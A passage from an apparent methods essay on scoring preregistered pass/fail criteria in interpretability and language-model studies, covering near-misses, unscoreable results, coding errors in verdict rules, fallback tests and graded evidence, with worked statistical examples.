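where *d* is the distance between the responses of the two models' programs when their inputs change. A positive *M* means that the labels brought the programs closer together, and the floor was 0.15. Four related measures had the same floor. Panossian applied all five to the raw responses and to a ranked version, once for changes to a single input and once for changes to two inputs together, which makes 20 checks.

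One check, for changes to two inputs, cleared the floor by 0.367, with *M* at 0.517 on the raw scale. In ten of the 19 failures, the measured effect was negative, which is the wrong sign. Panossian reads this pattern as a null rather than a near-miss. The rest of the gate supports this reading. Only 19 of all 108 evaluations of support criteria passed, and the score for matching programs to their theories was between 0.47 and 0.52, where guessing gives 0.5 and the gate required 0.80.

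The margins look different when compared with their standard errors, which readers can calculate from the results Panossian publishes for each of the 16 randomized blocks. The directional check in the table measures how much the labels improve the matching score beyond what response sizes alone can explain.

| Check | Measured | Margin | Standard error | *z* | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
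| Directional, two inputs, ranked | 0.078 | −0.072 | 0.058 | −1.2 | −0.05 to 0.20 |
| *M*, two inputs, ranked | 0.069 | −0.081 | 0.034 | −2.4 | −0.002 to 0.14 |
| *M*, one input, raw | 0.031 | −0.119 | 0.122 | −1.0 | −0.23 to 0.29 |
| *M*, two inputs, raw | 0.517 | +0.367 | 0.132 | +2.8 | 0.24 to 0.80 |

Panossian's text names the second row as the closest miss, but the published margins put the directional check closer. Relative to its standard error, the third row is closer than either, although its margin is the largest of the three. Its interval reaches almost twice the floor. The second row is the only one of these three misses whose interval stops short of 0.15. (These intervals treat the blocks as a sample from a wider population, which Panossian's own exact tests don't assume.)

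"Null" is therefore a fair description of the gate as a whole, but it doesn't mean that every effect is absent or even small. Panossian acknowledges that missing a threshold is not evidence that an effect of any particular size is absent, and that no positive control established what the experiment could have detected.

In a secondary analysis, the study applied the Bonferroni correction to its 20 tests, which lowered the *p*-value limit from 0.05 to 0.0025. The directional check on the raw scale for two inputs (*p* = 0.035) and *M* on the ranked scale (*p* = 0.028) met the original limit but not the corrected one. If there were no real effects and the tests were independent, two or more of the 20 *p*-values would fall below 0.05 about 26% of the time. The *p*-value for *M* on the ranked scale also rises to 0.057 when Panossian removes the block with the largest effect. Both results had already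 missed the 0.15 floor, so the correction didn't change the verdict.

### What one miss says about a rival explanation

Even a clear failure on one criterion has to be weighed against what the rival explanations predict. Suppose, as in the earlier odds calculation, that a rival has the same 90% chance as the true claim of passing each of five independent criteria, but that it has only a 5% chance of passing the sixth, which is meant to rule it out.

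If the result misses only the sixth, the five passes again make no difference. The likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the result is under one explanation than under the other, is

P(miss | rival) / P(miss | claim) = 0.95 / 0.10 = 9.5

in favour of the rival. If the result instead misses one of the other five, that miss is equally likely under both explanations, so its ratio is 0.10/0.10 = 1. The pass on the sixth still counts, with a ratio of 0.90/0.05 = 18 in favour of the claim. Against this rival, a result with that one miss is exactly as strong as a perfect one.

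But the missed criterion was presumably there to exclude some other rival, and the miss counts towards that one. Take two rivals to the claim that *v* represents formality. One is that *v* represents sentence length, and the other is that any strong push makes the text more formal. The wrong-concept control should exclude the first and the random-direction control the second. Let each rival have a 5% chance of meeting its own control and a 90% chance on everything else. If someone initially gives formality 70%, sentence length 20% and the generic push 10%, the probabilities become:

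| Result | Formality | Sentence length | Generic push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meets all six | 97.7% | 1.6% | 0.8% |
| Misses only the wrong-concept control | 26.9% | 72.9% | 0.2% |
| Misses only the random-direction control | 42.1% | 0.7% | 57.2% |

All three explanations have the same chance of failing the side-effects criterion, so missing only that criterion would leave their probabilities the same as in the first row. In practice there would probably be a fourth explanation, such as steering that damages the model in a way that happens to make its output sound formal, and the miss would make that explanation more likely.

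These figures use only pass or fail. A miss by 2 points should count for less than a miss by 10, and the standard error of 3.4 can be used to calculate how much less. If the measured lead is roughly normal, a 90% chance of reaching 10 implies an expected lead of 14.4 points, and a 5% chance implies 4.4. The likelihood ratio is the ratio of the two normal curves' heights at the measured lead. At the measured lead of 8, it is 3.3 to 1 in favour of sentence length, well below the 9.5 to 1 from the fail result alone. Someone who started at 3 to 1 in favour of formality would end up close to even. At a measured lead of 0, the ratio would be about 3,200 to 1 in favour of sentence length. At a lead of 9.5 points, it would slightly favour formality, even though that lead fails the criterion.

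The answer also depends on what the rival explanation predicts. An expected lead of 4.4 suits a direction that represents mostly length and some formality. If *v* represented only length, it should do about as well as the sentence-length direction, and the expected lead would be 0. A measured lead of 8 is more than two standard errors above that, and it favours formality by 2.8 to 1. The same near-miss can therefore support one version of the sentence-length explanation and count against another, so researchers who interpret misses this way should record in advance the lead each rival predicts, as well as the threshold.

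## What happens when a criterion cannot be scored or the rule is badly written?

Sometimes a criterion has no measured value, so its margin can't be calculated. The formality researchers might run out of computing time before they test the sentence-length direction, or the second model's replies might be too garbled to score. One factor in the product *g₁* × … × *g₆* then has no value. If the frozen rule doesn't cover this case, the researchers have to decide how to handle it when they already know the other five results.

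They could count the missing criterion as a failure, return no verdict, or drop the criterion and judge the claim on the rest:

| Criteria that have results | Count as failure | Return no verdict | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| All met | fail | no verdict | pass |
| At least one missed | fail | fail | fail |
| No results at all | fail | no verdict | pass |

In the middle row the product is zero whatever the missing factor would have been, so the choice makes no difference. (A missing validity criterion is an exception, because a missed support criterion may then mean nothing, and "no verdict" is the better answer.)

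Dropping a criterion lets a claim pass on less evidence than the rule required. Suppose, as before, that the sentence-length explanation has a 90% chance of passing each of five criteria and a 5% chance of passing the wrong-concept control. If the outcomes are independent, it passes all six criteria 0.9⁵ × 0.05 ≈ 3% of the time. Without the control, it passes 59% of the time. A true claim with a 90% chance on every criterion rises only from 53% to 59%.

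When a criterion cannot be scored, a study can count it as a failure or return no verdict. The same claims pass either way, but "fail" suggests that the researchers tested a claim and it fell short, which is misleading if nobody ran the test. However, counting missing results as failures gives researchers no reason to leave a difficult control unfinished.

### How an empty set of checks can pass

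A pass/fail gate can ignore missing results even if nobody decided that it should. *Silent Success* (Jeon, 2026) describes a software project in which each release had to pass a set of automatic checks. The software searches stored sensor readings for specified conditions, and two of the checks were meant to confirm that it stays silent when it should. Neither ran, because a database wasn't ready in the test environment. Another group completed only six of its eight checks. The gate passed anyway, and passes like this went on for about two weeks.

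The code counted violations only among the checks that had produced a result and passed if it found none, so it also passed when no check had produced a result. The product formula for a conjunctive gate has the same weakness, because a product with no factors equals 1 by convention, and 1 means a pass. "No criterion was missed" is equivalent to "all six criteria were met" only when all six have results.

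Jeon's repair compares the number of completed checks with the number that the project's definitions call for, so adding a check raises the expected count. It also adds a third result, "unable to determine", which blocks the release. The repaired gate immediately failed with six of eight checks completed, the same count it had been passing. Blocking makes sense here because someone has to decide whether to ship the software, and without a verdict it is safer not to. A scientific claim can usually be left undecided because the decision can wait.

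This is one developer's account of a private system, but the same mistake is easy to make in an interpretability gate. The wrong-concept control compares *v* with the strongest of three other directions. Suppose the code takes the maximum over whichever directions finished running, and the run for sentence length, the strongest of the three, crashes. If the best remaining direction raises the share of formal replies by only 15 points, *v*'s lead grows from 8 points to 16. Because the other five criteria were already met, the gate now passes.

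### Twenty-two passes, twelve failures and eight without a score

*Natural Ungrokking* (Li and Sreedhar, 2026) reports unscoreable predictions separately. The study trained small language models (11.5 million parameters) that learned to continue "Sue cried because" with "she". The models trained on web text lost this ability later in the same run. Of the 42 registered predictions, 22 passed, 12 failed and 8 were unscoreable. The success rate is therefore 52% if all registered predictions are counted, or 65% if only the scoreable ones are. Readers need all three counts to calculate both rates.

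Some of the unscoreable predictions concern a quantity that Li and Sreedhar call the contrast margin. On prompts with a girl's name, it is the average of

log *p*(she) − log *p*(he)

and it is positive when the model prefers "she". A training run counts as measurable only if this margin, after smoothing, reaches at least 0.5 at some point. For a verdict, at least two of the three runs in a condition have to be measurable.

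That requirement mattered when Li and Sreedhar tried, without success, to restore the lost rule by adding supporting sentences to the training data. About a third of the sentences had come after the collapse, so they registered a further test that put all of them before it. The behavioural prediction failed because none of the three runs showed a valid recovery. Only one run passed the instrument check, so the predictions about the margin could not be scored. Li and Sreedhar had named this combination of outcomes in advance as "behavioral non-rescue, mechanism unscoreable".

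Li and Sreedhar also registered falsifiers, which are results that would count heavily against a whole part of the argument, and report that two of seven were triggered. The falsifier for the timing test could not have been triggered, because it required the instrument check to pass. Li and Sreedhar say that it rests on less evidence than the others, but their tally still includes it among the five that were not triggered. Jeon's gate similarly treated "no violation observed" as "no violation".

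The instrument check also isn't fully independent of the claims, because the predictions are about the preference for "she" and the check removes runs in which that preference was never strong. In the main restoration experiment, the two measurable runs at one dose ended with margins of +0.12 and +0.48. The published average for that dose is +0.16, which implies that the third run ended at about −0.12, contrary to the prediction. The average was positive even with that run included, so the pass didn't depend on the check. But a validity criterion that tends to remove unfavourable runs can bias a verdict towards a pass.

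In a separate experiment, Li and Sreedhar destroyed the rule by changing "she" to "he" after girls' names. At the middle dose, the rule disappeared in all three runs, as predicted, but the edit also damaged unrelated abilities in two of them. This failed another of the study's validity checks, so they voided the behavioural prediction instead of counting it as a pass. They write that every scored prediction about removing the rule was correct, but only three of the five were scored. A gate requiring all five would have returned no verdict.

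### Missing answers inside a score

A single criterion can have missing data, as when a model gives no readable answer to some questions. How researchers treat the missing cases can even reverse the direction of a result, so they should at least publish how many cases each comparison covers, as Zhang and Lu did for the 47 scenes in their matched control.

*What Does a Harness Repair?* has a good example. The study tests prompts and settings around language models, and its scorer marks unreadable answers as wrong. On school mathematics problems, the researchers compared two settings for SmolLM3-3B, a small open model. In one, the model could reason in writing but had only 512 tokens for the reasoning and the answer together. In the other, it answered without the reasoning step and had 1,500 tokens. The second setting was 10.8 percentage points more accurate. The researchers split the difference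 into three parts:

Δ = Δ_V + Δ_B + Δ_L = 0.197 − 0.036 − 0.053 = 0.108

Δ_V comes from problems where only the setting without reasoning gave a readable answer, Δ_B from problems where both settings did, and Δ_L from problems where only the reasoning setting did. The whole gain is in Δ_V. Dropping every problem with an unreadable answer would have left only Δ_B and made the setting without reasoning look worse.

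Both calculations are legitimate, but they measure different things. Counting unreadable answers as wrong shows which setting produces more correct answers under these limits. Dropping them shows which setting is right more often on the problems where both produce a readable answer, which are probably easier than average. A frozen rule has to specify which calculation the criterion uses.

For one hypothesis, the researchers also had to decide when a whole claim was unscoreable. They planted known faults in an evaluation pipeline and asked whether a replication through the same pipeline would reproduce the distortion. They treated a combination of fault and model as evaluable only if the fault could have moved the score by more than 5 points, and for most faults they calculated the largest possible shift without looking at accuracy. 20 of the 21 combinations were evaluable. In the first of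 the four studies, the correction for multiple tests stayed at 16 however many combinations dropped out, so losing one couldn't make the test easier for the others. Shan's 30 unmeasured candidates stayed in the correction for the same reason.

### When the code doesn't match the text

Even with complete data, the program that computes the verdict may apply a different rule from the one the researchers registered. The two clearest cases come from outside interpretability. One study examined the replies of AI agents and the other examined the accuracy of edits to a shared decision rule, but neither error depends on what was being studied.

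Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*, edited an agent's written self-description, gave the agent a set of stored memories, then restored the original description and measured how much of the changed behaviour remained. The result is a ratio, where 0 means that the agent's answers returned to the baseline and 1 means that they stayed as far from it as before the restoration. Tallam tested two models with two distance measures, giving four results. The registered rule required the lower end of the 95% interval to exceed 0.30 on at least one measure in *each* model, but the code accepted a single result above 0.30 in *either* model.

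With A₁ and A₂ for the first model's results and B₁ and B₂ for the second's, the two rules are

registered: (A₁ or A₂) and (B₁ or B₂)

coded: A₁ or A₂ or B₁ or B₂

Six of the 16 possible patterns of results pass the coded rule but fail the registered one. If all four true ratios were exactly 0.30 and the results were independent, each would have a 2.5% chance of meeting the threshold. About 10% of studies would then pass the coded rule, and about 0.2% would pass the registered one.

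The error made no difference this time, because the four lower ends were between 0.719 and 0.938. Tallam corrected the code 42 seconds after saving the verdict and disclosed the order of events. The written rule predated the run by two days, but only Tallam's private records supported that date until a later deposit in a public archive.

The coding error did change the verdict in *Owned Edits to a Shared Decision Rule* (O'Hare, 2026). O'Hare's method lets several organisations add private exceptions to a published rule without sharing the records behind them. The first confirmatory run had to show that the method was about as accurate as seven alternatives. It also had to show, in each of 100 random draws of the data, that an alternative called Ditto could disclose at least ten times as much information as O'Hare's method. The plan defined disclosure by the numbers that each organisation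 transmits, but the code counted only those that had changed. In one draw none had changed, so the code recorded zero disclosure for Ditto, and the endpoint failed.

When O'Hare counted transmitted numbers, as the plan specified, the endpoint passed. The accuracy results were identical in both versions, and O'Hare kept the original output and reported both verdicts. The same miscount appears in the list of deviations for an earlier exploratory run, so the code was presumably reused. O'Hare removed the disclosure clause from the next plan, reasoning that it was almost certain to pass with correct counting. A clause that is almost certain to pass adds very little evidence for the claim, but a bug in scoring it can still fail the gate.

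### When the text itself is unclear

Registered text can't settle a dispute if it has more than one reasonable reading. Li and Sreedhar predicted that certain unrelated abilities would stay "within noise" of their original level, and had to choose a numerical limit when scoring the prediction. They chose 0.05 and logged it before computing the verdict. All the values were between 0.98 and 1.00, so a limit of 0.03 would also have given a pass. If the values had been more scattered, the choice of limit could have decided the outcome.

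The order of the labels in a rule can matter as well. In *What Does a Harness Repair?*, each claim about a planted fault depends on three intervals. The claim fails if any interval clearly misses its boundary, and it is inconclusive if none does but the claim still doesn't hold. If the rule had instead called a claim inconclusive whenever any interval crossed its boundary, without saying which label took priority, a claim with one clear miss and one crossing interval would fit both labels. Two careful readers could then report different numbers of failures from the same data.

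When a disputed reading of the rule changes the verdict, the safest course is to report both verdicts and claim a pass only if the result passes under both. The scoring software needs to be checked as carefully as the rule's wording. One of the study's comparisons held under the frozen scorer but failed under a stricter one the researchers ran as a check. The frozen scorer determines the official verdict, but readers should know that the verdict depends on which scorer is used.

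### Which corrections are legitimate

Researchers can correct a rule freely before the deciding data exist, as long as they date the change and keep the old version. Li and Sreedhar added their timing test as an amendment of this kind, after the first restoration results but before any of the new training runs. They also ruled out adding training runs to a condition once they had read its verdict.

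A flawed criterion can be caught early and still be corrected badly. Tallam's plan for a larger study includes a condition with the original self-description and no memories. The baseline agent gets exactly the same input, so the condition's distance from the baseline is zero apart from random variation. One registered criterion requires this distance to be smaller than the distance caused by the edit, so it is almost certain to be met. Tallam points out the problem and adds a second ratio, but its denominator is the same near-zero distance. If that distance is zero throughout, the plan counts the undefined ratio as a sign that memory matters, although identical inputs are enough to produce it.

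After the data are collected, a correction is legitimate only if it follows necessarily from the written text. Someone who knew the text but not the results should reach the same correction, and the researchers should apply it whichever way it changes the verdict. They should also publish the verdicts from before and after the correction. O'Hare's correction meets these conditions even though it turned a failure into a pass, because the plan had already defined disclosure by what each organisation transmits.

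Such errors are best found before they can affect anything. For their main intervention experiments, Li and Sreedhar had a second program written from the registered text, without reference to the first program's code. The two programs had to produce the same 19 verdicts on made-up data before anyone read a real result. Such a test would probably have caught Tallam's error if the made-up data had included a case where only one model met the threshold. Jeon recommends including a case in which every check fails to run.

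Some procedural errors cannot be corrected. In the fourth study of *What Does a Harness Repair?*, the procedure required the researchers to commit certain file hashes before the first replication call, but they didn't. They recorded the deviation and reported all of the study's results as descriptive, with no confirmatory verdicts.

### Should a plainly mistaken threshold bind?

One objection is that a mistaken criterion provides no evidence about the claim. If a counter is broken or a threshold makes no sense, rejecting a true claim because of it only follows procedure, and readers would learn more from the corrected result.

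Li and Sreedhar predicted that the rules the model lost would be those with the least support in the web text, relative to the competing pattern. The prediction failed under their registered counter, which counted only names that the model reads as a single token and found no girls' names in the web data. With a simpler counter, the lost rules had the least relative support, as predicted. Li and Sreedhar still counted the prediction as failed, and they reserved the revised prediction for training runs that nobody had examined.

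Readers lose little if the verdict stands, since they can see both counts and discount the failure if they find the explanation convincing. Changing the verdict would do more harm, because researchers look harder for mistakes after a failure than after a pass. If they correct only the errors that hurt them, the errors that helped them stay in the record, and the share of false passes goes up even if every correction is right.

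A criterion that looks mistaken may still have detected a real problem. O'Hare required that the method propose exceptions in at most 10% of cases when the outcomes in the records were shuffled at random. It did so in 46% of cases in one run and 76% in the next. O'Hare argues that the criterion was partly at fault, since a stricter rule does fit shuffled records better, but still reports it as failed. A later, more suitable check used the published rule's own decisions with 10% of them flipped, so any exception the method proposed was wrong. The rate was 4.3% overall, within the 5% limit, but 6.2% when each organisation had 100 records, so the problem was real but much smaller than the original results implied.

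The objection is strongest when the mistake is obvious from the plan's text alone. If the formality plan required a rise of 200 percentage points instead of 20, anyone could see that no result could meet it, and the researchers should report the failure under the rule as written alongside the verdict with a threshold of 20. But nobody reading the plan beforehand would have called the 10-point lead required in the wrong-concept control a mistake, and a measured lead of 8 is no reason to treat it as one.

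## What can be claimed and done after a gate fails?

Suppose the researchers accept that their claim that *v* represents formality fails, with a lead of 8 points where the rule required 10. They could report that the experiment did not confirm the claim, that *v* does not represent formality, or that the experiment was inconclusive. The failed gate alone supports only the first statement.

A failed gate is, by itself, only weak evidence against the claim. In the earlier examples, a true claim passed all six criteria 53% of the time, and the sentence-length explanation passed them 3% of the time. Their failure rates are therefore 47% and 97%, so a failure multiplies the odds on the claim by 0.47/0.97, or about a half. Someone who started at 3 to 1 in favour of formality would still favour it at about 1.5 to 1. A pass would have multiplied the odds by about 18. Knowing which criterion failed,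 and by how much, can change the odds far more than knowing only that the gate failed.

Researchers can call a claim false only if the measurement worked, a true claim would have met the criterion, and the result was clearly on the wrong side of it. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (Pinto, 2026) compared the steering strength a model needs in ordinary chat with the strength it needs as an agent, using tools over several turns. A formula for predicting the difference had ranked four models perfectly, and then five. Before measuring Gemma-3-12B, Pinto registered the prediction that it would need more strength as an agent, and specified that a negative difference with an interval excluding zero would refute the prediction. Gemma needed only 62% of the chat strength, and the interval excluded zero, so Pinto reported the prediction as refuted.

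Another of Pinto's experiments tested whether results change when an agent reuses stored calculations from earlier turns instead of recomputing them. Pinto generated 7,400 responses with each method, but the gate required both sets to cover exactly the same test items, and one covered 199 while the other covered 200. Pinto therefore reported the main questions as not scored, which is not the same as finding that reuse has no effect. The requirement was probably too strict, and a plan to compare only the shared items would have avoided the problem.

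### A probe that failed its announced test

Working out which statement applies can take several further experiments. In *Before the Choice*, Sion (2026) asked whether a language model's activations just before it chooses between two paths contain information about the path it would reject. Gemma-4-31B-it, an open model with about 31 billion parameters, read a list of rules that specified which state leads to which and where the rewards are, then answered A or B.

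The probe had to identify the second state on the rejected path from six candidate labels. Sion tested it on pairs of problems that differed in the rejected path but had the same best choice, and counted a pair as correct only if the probe got both problems right. Guessing would succeed on 1 pair in 36, or 2.8%.

The gate compared the probe with four simpler ways of finding the label. The lower end of the 95% interval for the probe's lead had to be above zero in all four comparisons, which makes this an intersection-union test. The plan also required at least 180 usable pairs from 100 families, where a family is a set of variants of one problem. The test set had 293 pairs from 200 families, and the probe got 2.0% of the pairs right.

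| Alternative | Its accuracy | Probe's lead (points) | 95% interval | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the averaged word embeddings of the prompt | 0.0% | +2.0 | 0.7 to 3.8 | yes |
| Probe trained on shuffled answers | 2.0% | 0.0 | −2.1 to 2.0 | no |
| Seven features of the text, plus the model's choice | 19.5% | −17.4 | −22.0 to −12.9 | no |
| Identifying other states and choosing from the rest | about 2.0% | +0.1 | −1.6 to 2.0 | no |

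The failure was no surprise, because the probe had already done badly on the development data, with 3.0% against 15.6% for the text features. Sion ran the registered test without changing the probe and closed the hypothesis as "NOT MET".

The claim that this probe finds the rejected state better than simple text features do is easy to confuse with the claim that the model represents the path it rejects. The third row of the table is strong evidence against the first claim for these problems, since the whole interval is below zero. The table provides little evidence about the second claim unless the probe could have detected such a representation.

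Sion found on the development data that the failed probe could not reliably identify even labels printed in the prompt, such as the first state on the chosen path. But a simple linear probe could read the model's choice from the activations with 97% to 100% accuracy. The failed probe had represented each candidate label by a fixed vector for its random name, regardless of how the label was described in the prompt.

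Sion had dropped a smaller model beforehand because it got only 9 of 16 easy choices right, but set no similar requirement for the probe. Requiring the probe to find a printed label would probably have stopped the study before it used the test data.

### Repairing the instrument, then the question

The next version of the probe replaced the fixed vectors with the model's own activations at the point where it reads each label. Its best configuration identified the rejected state in about 69% of development pairs. But each problem had only two second states, one on each path, so the probe could have succeeded without any information specific to the rejected path, by identifying the chosen state and picking the other. A control that did this scored 82%. Sion had already written and hashed a plan for a new confirmatory test, but suspended it before generating any data.

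The problems had to change, so in the new design the rejected path splits into two branches, one leading to a reward and the other to a dead end. Paired problems swap the two branches but keep the best choice and the candidate labels the same. In the main condition, the activations for the two labels are also identical across the pair, so a decoder that uses only those activations and the model's choice must give the same answer to both problems and is right exactly half the time.

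On the first run, the probe was right 47.9% of the time. It also found a simple label on the chosen path only 39.9% of the time, and the plan required 80%, so Sion classified the result as inconclusive. With more training data and a different layer, the probe found that label 88.6% of the time and identified the continuation of the chosen path with 75.6% accuracy. Its accuracy for the rejected path was 52.1% (interval 48.0% to 55.7%).

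This is better evidence than the original failure, because the probe had now succeeded in reading comparable information. It is still not evidence that the model lacks the information. When the rules came in a different order, so that the labels' own activations could differ within a pair, accuracy on the rejected path rose to 70.3%. Sion labelled all of this exploratory and concluded that the rejected continuation was "not detected".

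### Why the test data could not serve again

It would have been easy to run the improved probe on the original 293 pairs, but Sion treated the test set as used up.

Each further probe tried on the same data adds a chance of a false pass. Researchers can correct for this if they list all the attempts in advance, but not if they design each attempt in response to the last result. A probe adjusted to the quirks of these 200 families could have far more than a 2.5% chance of passing on them, even if it would fail on others.

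The test results influenced the later work. One state on the chosen path had a relatively high score, 36.3% where guessing gives 16.7%, and Sion says that early observations like this motivated some of the diagnostics. Using the same pairs to test whether the chosen path is easier to read would have meant confirming the idea with the observation that suggested it.

After a gate fails, researchers can still use the same test data to find bugs, check calculations or develop new ideas, as long as they label the results exploratory. Another attempt on new data has its own valid error rate, but readers need to know how many attempts there were.

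New data would have been cheap, since a program writes the problems and recording the activations for all 4,800 test problems cost about 75 cents. Sion nevertheless decided against a new test of the final design. With 600 families, the estimated power was only about 35% if the true advantage was 2 points. Reaching 80% power would take about 1,900 families, by the sample-size formula used earlier. A test of that size was probably affordable, since computing for the whole project reportedly cost about $4. A better reason for stopping is that a probe with 52% accuracy would provide little information about how the model represents rejected paths, even if its advantage over guessing were real.

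### When every registered hypothesis fails

In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) studied how a language model's answers and apparent confidence change when a user pushes back. Both hypotheses in the pilot plan failed.

One prediction was that a probe would predict whether the model's answer was correct after misleading persuasion, and would do so better than the confidence the model states in words. The probe's advantage was 0.06, with an interval that included zero, which Tran describes as inconclusive. The other prediction was that persuasion would raise the stated confidence but not the probe's estimate. In Qwen2.5-7B, stated confidence fell by 0.17 instead. This contradicts the predicted rise for that model but not for models in general, because stated confidence rose in later exploratory work on Phi-4.

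The plan called for continuing with no surviving hypothesis in this case. Tran labelled everything that followed exploratory, except two later preregistered studies.

The exploratory label turned out to matter. A central finding was that the probe's score rises even when the model repeats a wrong answer, which suggests that the score follows the answer the model keeps rather than the correct one. This happened in all 24 combinations of model and dataset, but the probes had been scored on the same questions they were trained on. When Tran repeated the analysis with held-out questions, the finding held for two models but not for four others.

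Another finding went on to a preregistered test. The finding was that if a model repeats a wrong answer when asked again, further requests almost never correct it unless the user supplies the right answer. Tran registered that the finding would not hold for a model if any message without an answer in it corrected 15% or more of these errors. Under the registered scoring, no message reached 15%.

This rule has the opposite weakness to a conjunctive gate, because a small sample makes a true exception easy to miss. In one model, a message corrected 6 of 61 errors, or 9.8%, but the interval extended to 19.8%. Tran acknowledges that an observed rate below the limit is weaker evidence than an interval that excludes it, and later tested about 300 new errors in each of two models. The new intervals excluded 15% for most messages, but not for one that simply invited another answer.

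### Refusing to open the gate afterwards

Pinto's most ambitious experiment would have edited the instructions that tell an agent how to format its work, to see whether this changed the steering strength the agent needed. It was expected to cost about $205. The plan allowed it to start only if a free preliminary check showed that a cheap measurement could rank the possible edits. The check covered six combinations of model family and readout point (the stage at which the measurement is taken), and none passed, so the experiment never ran.

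Pinto then examined whether part of the experiment could go ahead without the forecast. That part needed two suitable model families, but no way of combining the readout points under the registered rule gave two. Counting only the first readout point would have given two. Pinto published this alternative but refused to use it, because it meant choosing the readout point after seeing which one would open the gate.

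The check was there to show that the measurement worked, and choosing the most favourable readout point afterwards would make the measurement look more reliable than it was. This would be true even if the gate controlled only whether to spend money on the experiment, which would have produced new data and still had to meet its own criteria. The first readout point could be written into a new plan and checked on fresh prompts. Shan's study treated its near-miss in a similar way, and did not promote a candidate that would have passed with a smaller family of tests.

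Pinto also withdrew two planned figures. The plan included a null-result version of each, but drawing an effect of zero would have implied that someone had measured the effect.

### Fallback tests

After a conjunctive gate fails, researchers can make no confirmatory claim, even about criteria that the result met easily. Statisticians working on co-primary endpoints in drug trials have developed fallback tests for this problem. The joint test stays unchanged, but if it fails, a stricter test can still support a claim about a single endpoint.

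The formality gate's random-direction and wrong-concept controls can serve as an example. Suppose the researchers had registered a one-sided test for each, at a level α of 2.5%, together with this rule:

- If both *p*-values are at most 0.025, both criteria are met and the joint claim passes.
- Otherwise, the criterion with the smaller *p*-value may be claimed alone if that value is at most 0.0125.

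For two tests, this is Hochberg's procedure. With 400 prompts, *v* made 66% of replies formal and the strongest random direction made 41% formal, a lead of 25 points against the required 15. The standard error is about 3.4 points, so *z* is 2.9 and *p* is about 0.002. For the wrong-concept control, *p* is about 0.72.

The joint claim still fails. But *p* = 0.002 is below 0.0125, so the researchers may claim as a confirmatory result that *v* beats random directions by more than 15 points. If that lead had been 22 points, *p* would have been about 0.02, which is low enough to pass its part of the joint test but not to support a separate claim.

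The stricter limit keeps the chance of any false claim, joint or single, at 2.5%. If only one criterion is truly unmet, a false claim requires that criterion's *p*-value to be at most 0.025, which happens at most 2.5% of the time. If both are truly unmet, a false claim occurs when the smaller *p*-value is at most α/2, or when both lie between α/2 and α. For independent tests at the boundary of their thresholds, the probability is

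(α − α²/4) + α²/4 = α

The joint test alone would lead to a false claim here only α² of the time, or about 0.06%. The fallback uses the rest of the permitted error. The two controls in the example are positively correlated, which doesn't raise the error rate above α when the test statistics are jointly normal. Negative correlation can raise it slightly above α.

Testing the criteria in a fixed order requires no assumption about how their results are correlated. The researchers could test the random-direction control first, at the full 2.5% level, and test the wrong-concept control only if the first passes. The joint claim still requires both to pass. The researchers can make a false claim only if the first truly unmet criterion in the order passes its test, which happens at most 2.5% of the time. But if the first test fails, they can't claim the second criterion, however strong its result.

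Before seeing the deciding data, researchers who use either method in an interpretability study have to register a proper test for each criterion, the levels or the order, and the exact wording of each single claim. No fallback claim should be allowed unless all the validity criteria are met, since a broken scoring program would undermine the single claims as well.

The wording of a fallback claim matters because a claim can be true and uninteresting. Sion's probe beat the averaged word embeddings, and the interval for the difference was above zero, so a registered fallback might have allowed a claim about that comparison. But the probe was right on only 2.0% of pairs, below the 2.8% expected from guessing. The claim that *v* beats random directions is more useful, but it would be just as true if *v* represented sentence length, so it can't support a claim about formality, even as a fallback.

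### Reporting the verdict with the detail

A good report of a failed gate gives the verdict and the reason for it in the same place. For the formality direction, the summary could read: "Under the frozen rule, the experiment did not confirm that *v* represents formality. *v* beat a sentence-length direction by 8 points (95% interval 1 to 15), but the rule required 10. The result met the other five criteria." The main text would give the value, threshold and interval for every criterion, report whether the validity checks passed, mark each further finding as confirmatory or exploratory, and identify which data the researchers had used up.

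The abstract needs particular care because many people read nothing else. Sion's abstract reports that the probe missed its criterion, gives its score next to that of the text features, and warns that the results don't establish an absence. Pinto's abstract reports the refuted prediction but not the experiment that never ran, which appears later in the paper. Tran openly reports the failure of the project's two original hypotheses in the body of the paper, but the abstract mentions only the later preregistered replications, which mostly went as expected.

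## Would graded evidence serve better than pass or fail?

When a report gives the value, threshold and interval for every criterion, readers can judge the claim from those figures. A pass/fail verdict adds no evidence and has some drawbacks.

A pass/fail verdict discards information about how close a result came. The formality gate reduced six margins to a single zero, and a direction that missed all six criteria would have got the same zero. Suppose someone wants to estimate the true lead of *v* over the sentence-length direction from many groups' results. If the true lead is exactly at the threshold, 100 pass/fail verdicts give about as precise an estimate as 64 measured leads. If it lies two standard errors away, they give about as precise an estimate as only 13, because nearly all the verdicts are the same. A defender of the gate can reply that researchers are free to publish the margins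 too, and that the verdict is for people who have to decide, for example, whether to fund a follow-up. But publishing the margins doesn't help people who read only the abstract.

Gates also give nearly identical results opposite verdicts. With a threshold of 0.50, a score of 0.49 fails and a score of 0.51 passes, even if the standard error is 0.03. If the true score is exactly 0.50, an experiment and its replication will get opposite verdicts half the time. Defenders of gates can reply that any decision needs a cut-off. If researchers publish a score without a verdict, each reader chooses a cut-off after seeing the result, and readers who like the claim will probably choose a lower one. Adding an "undecided" verdict between pass and fail makes the jump smaller but requires a second cut-off.

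The hardest complaint to answer is that gates reward researchers for setting few criteria or low thresholds. The true claim that passes the six-criterion gate 53% of the time would pass a gate with only one of those criteria 90% of the time. Researchers who leave out the wrong-concept control can report that their claim met every preregistered criterion, while more careful researchers report a failure.

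Graded scores can be gamed in a different way, though, by adding easy criteria. Adding four to the formality gate would raise its score from 5 out of 6 (83%) to 9 out of 10 (90%), but the gate would still fail, because an extra criterion can never turn a fail into a pass. In either system, readers need to know which false claims the criteria would reject, and the best way to find out is to run the criteria on claims known to be false.

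### Allowing one miss

The smallest change would be to keep the verdict but tolerate one missed criterion. In the six-criterion example, most of the rejected true claims missed only one, so this would raise their pass rate from 53% to 89%:

P(true claim meets at least five) = 0.9⁶ + 6 × 0.1 × 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.89

The trouble comes from the sentence-length explanation, with its 90% chance on each of five criteria and 5% chance on the wrong-concept control. It can now pass by meeting the other five, whatever happens on the control, or by missing one of the five and meeting the control by luck:

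P(rival meets at least five) = 0.9⁵ + (5 × 0.1 × 0.9⁴) × 0.05 ≈ 0.59 + 0.02 = 0.61

Under the strict rule, this rival passes only 3% of the time, and a pass multiplies the odds on the true claim by about 18. Under the looser rule, a single exemption is enough for the rival to pass, so a pass multiplies those odds by only about 1.5 and does little to distinguish the true claim from the rival.

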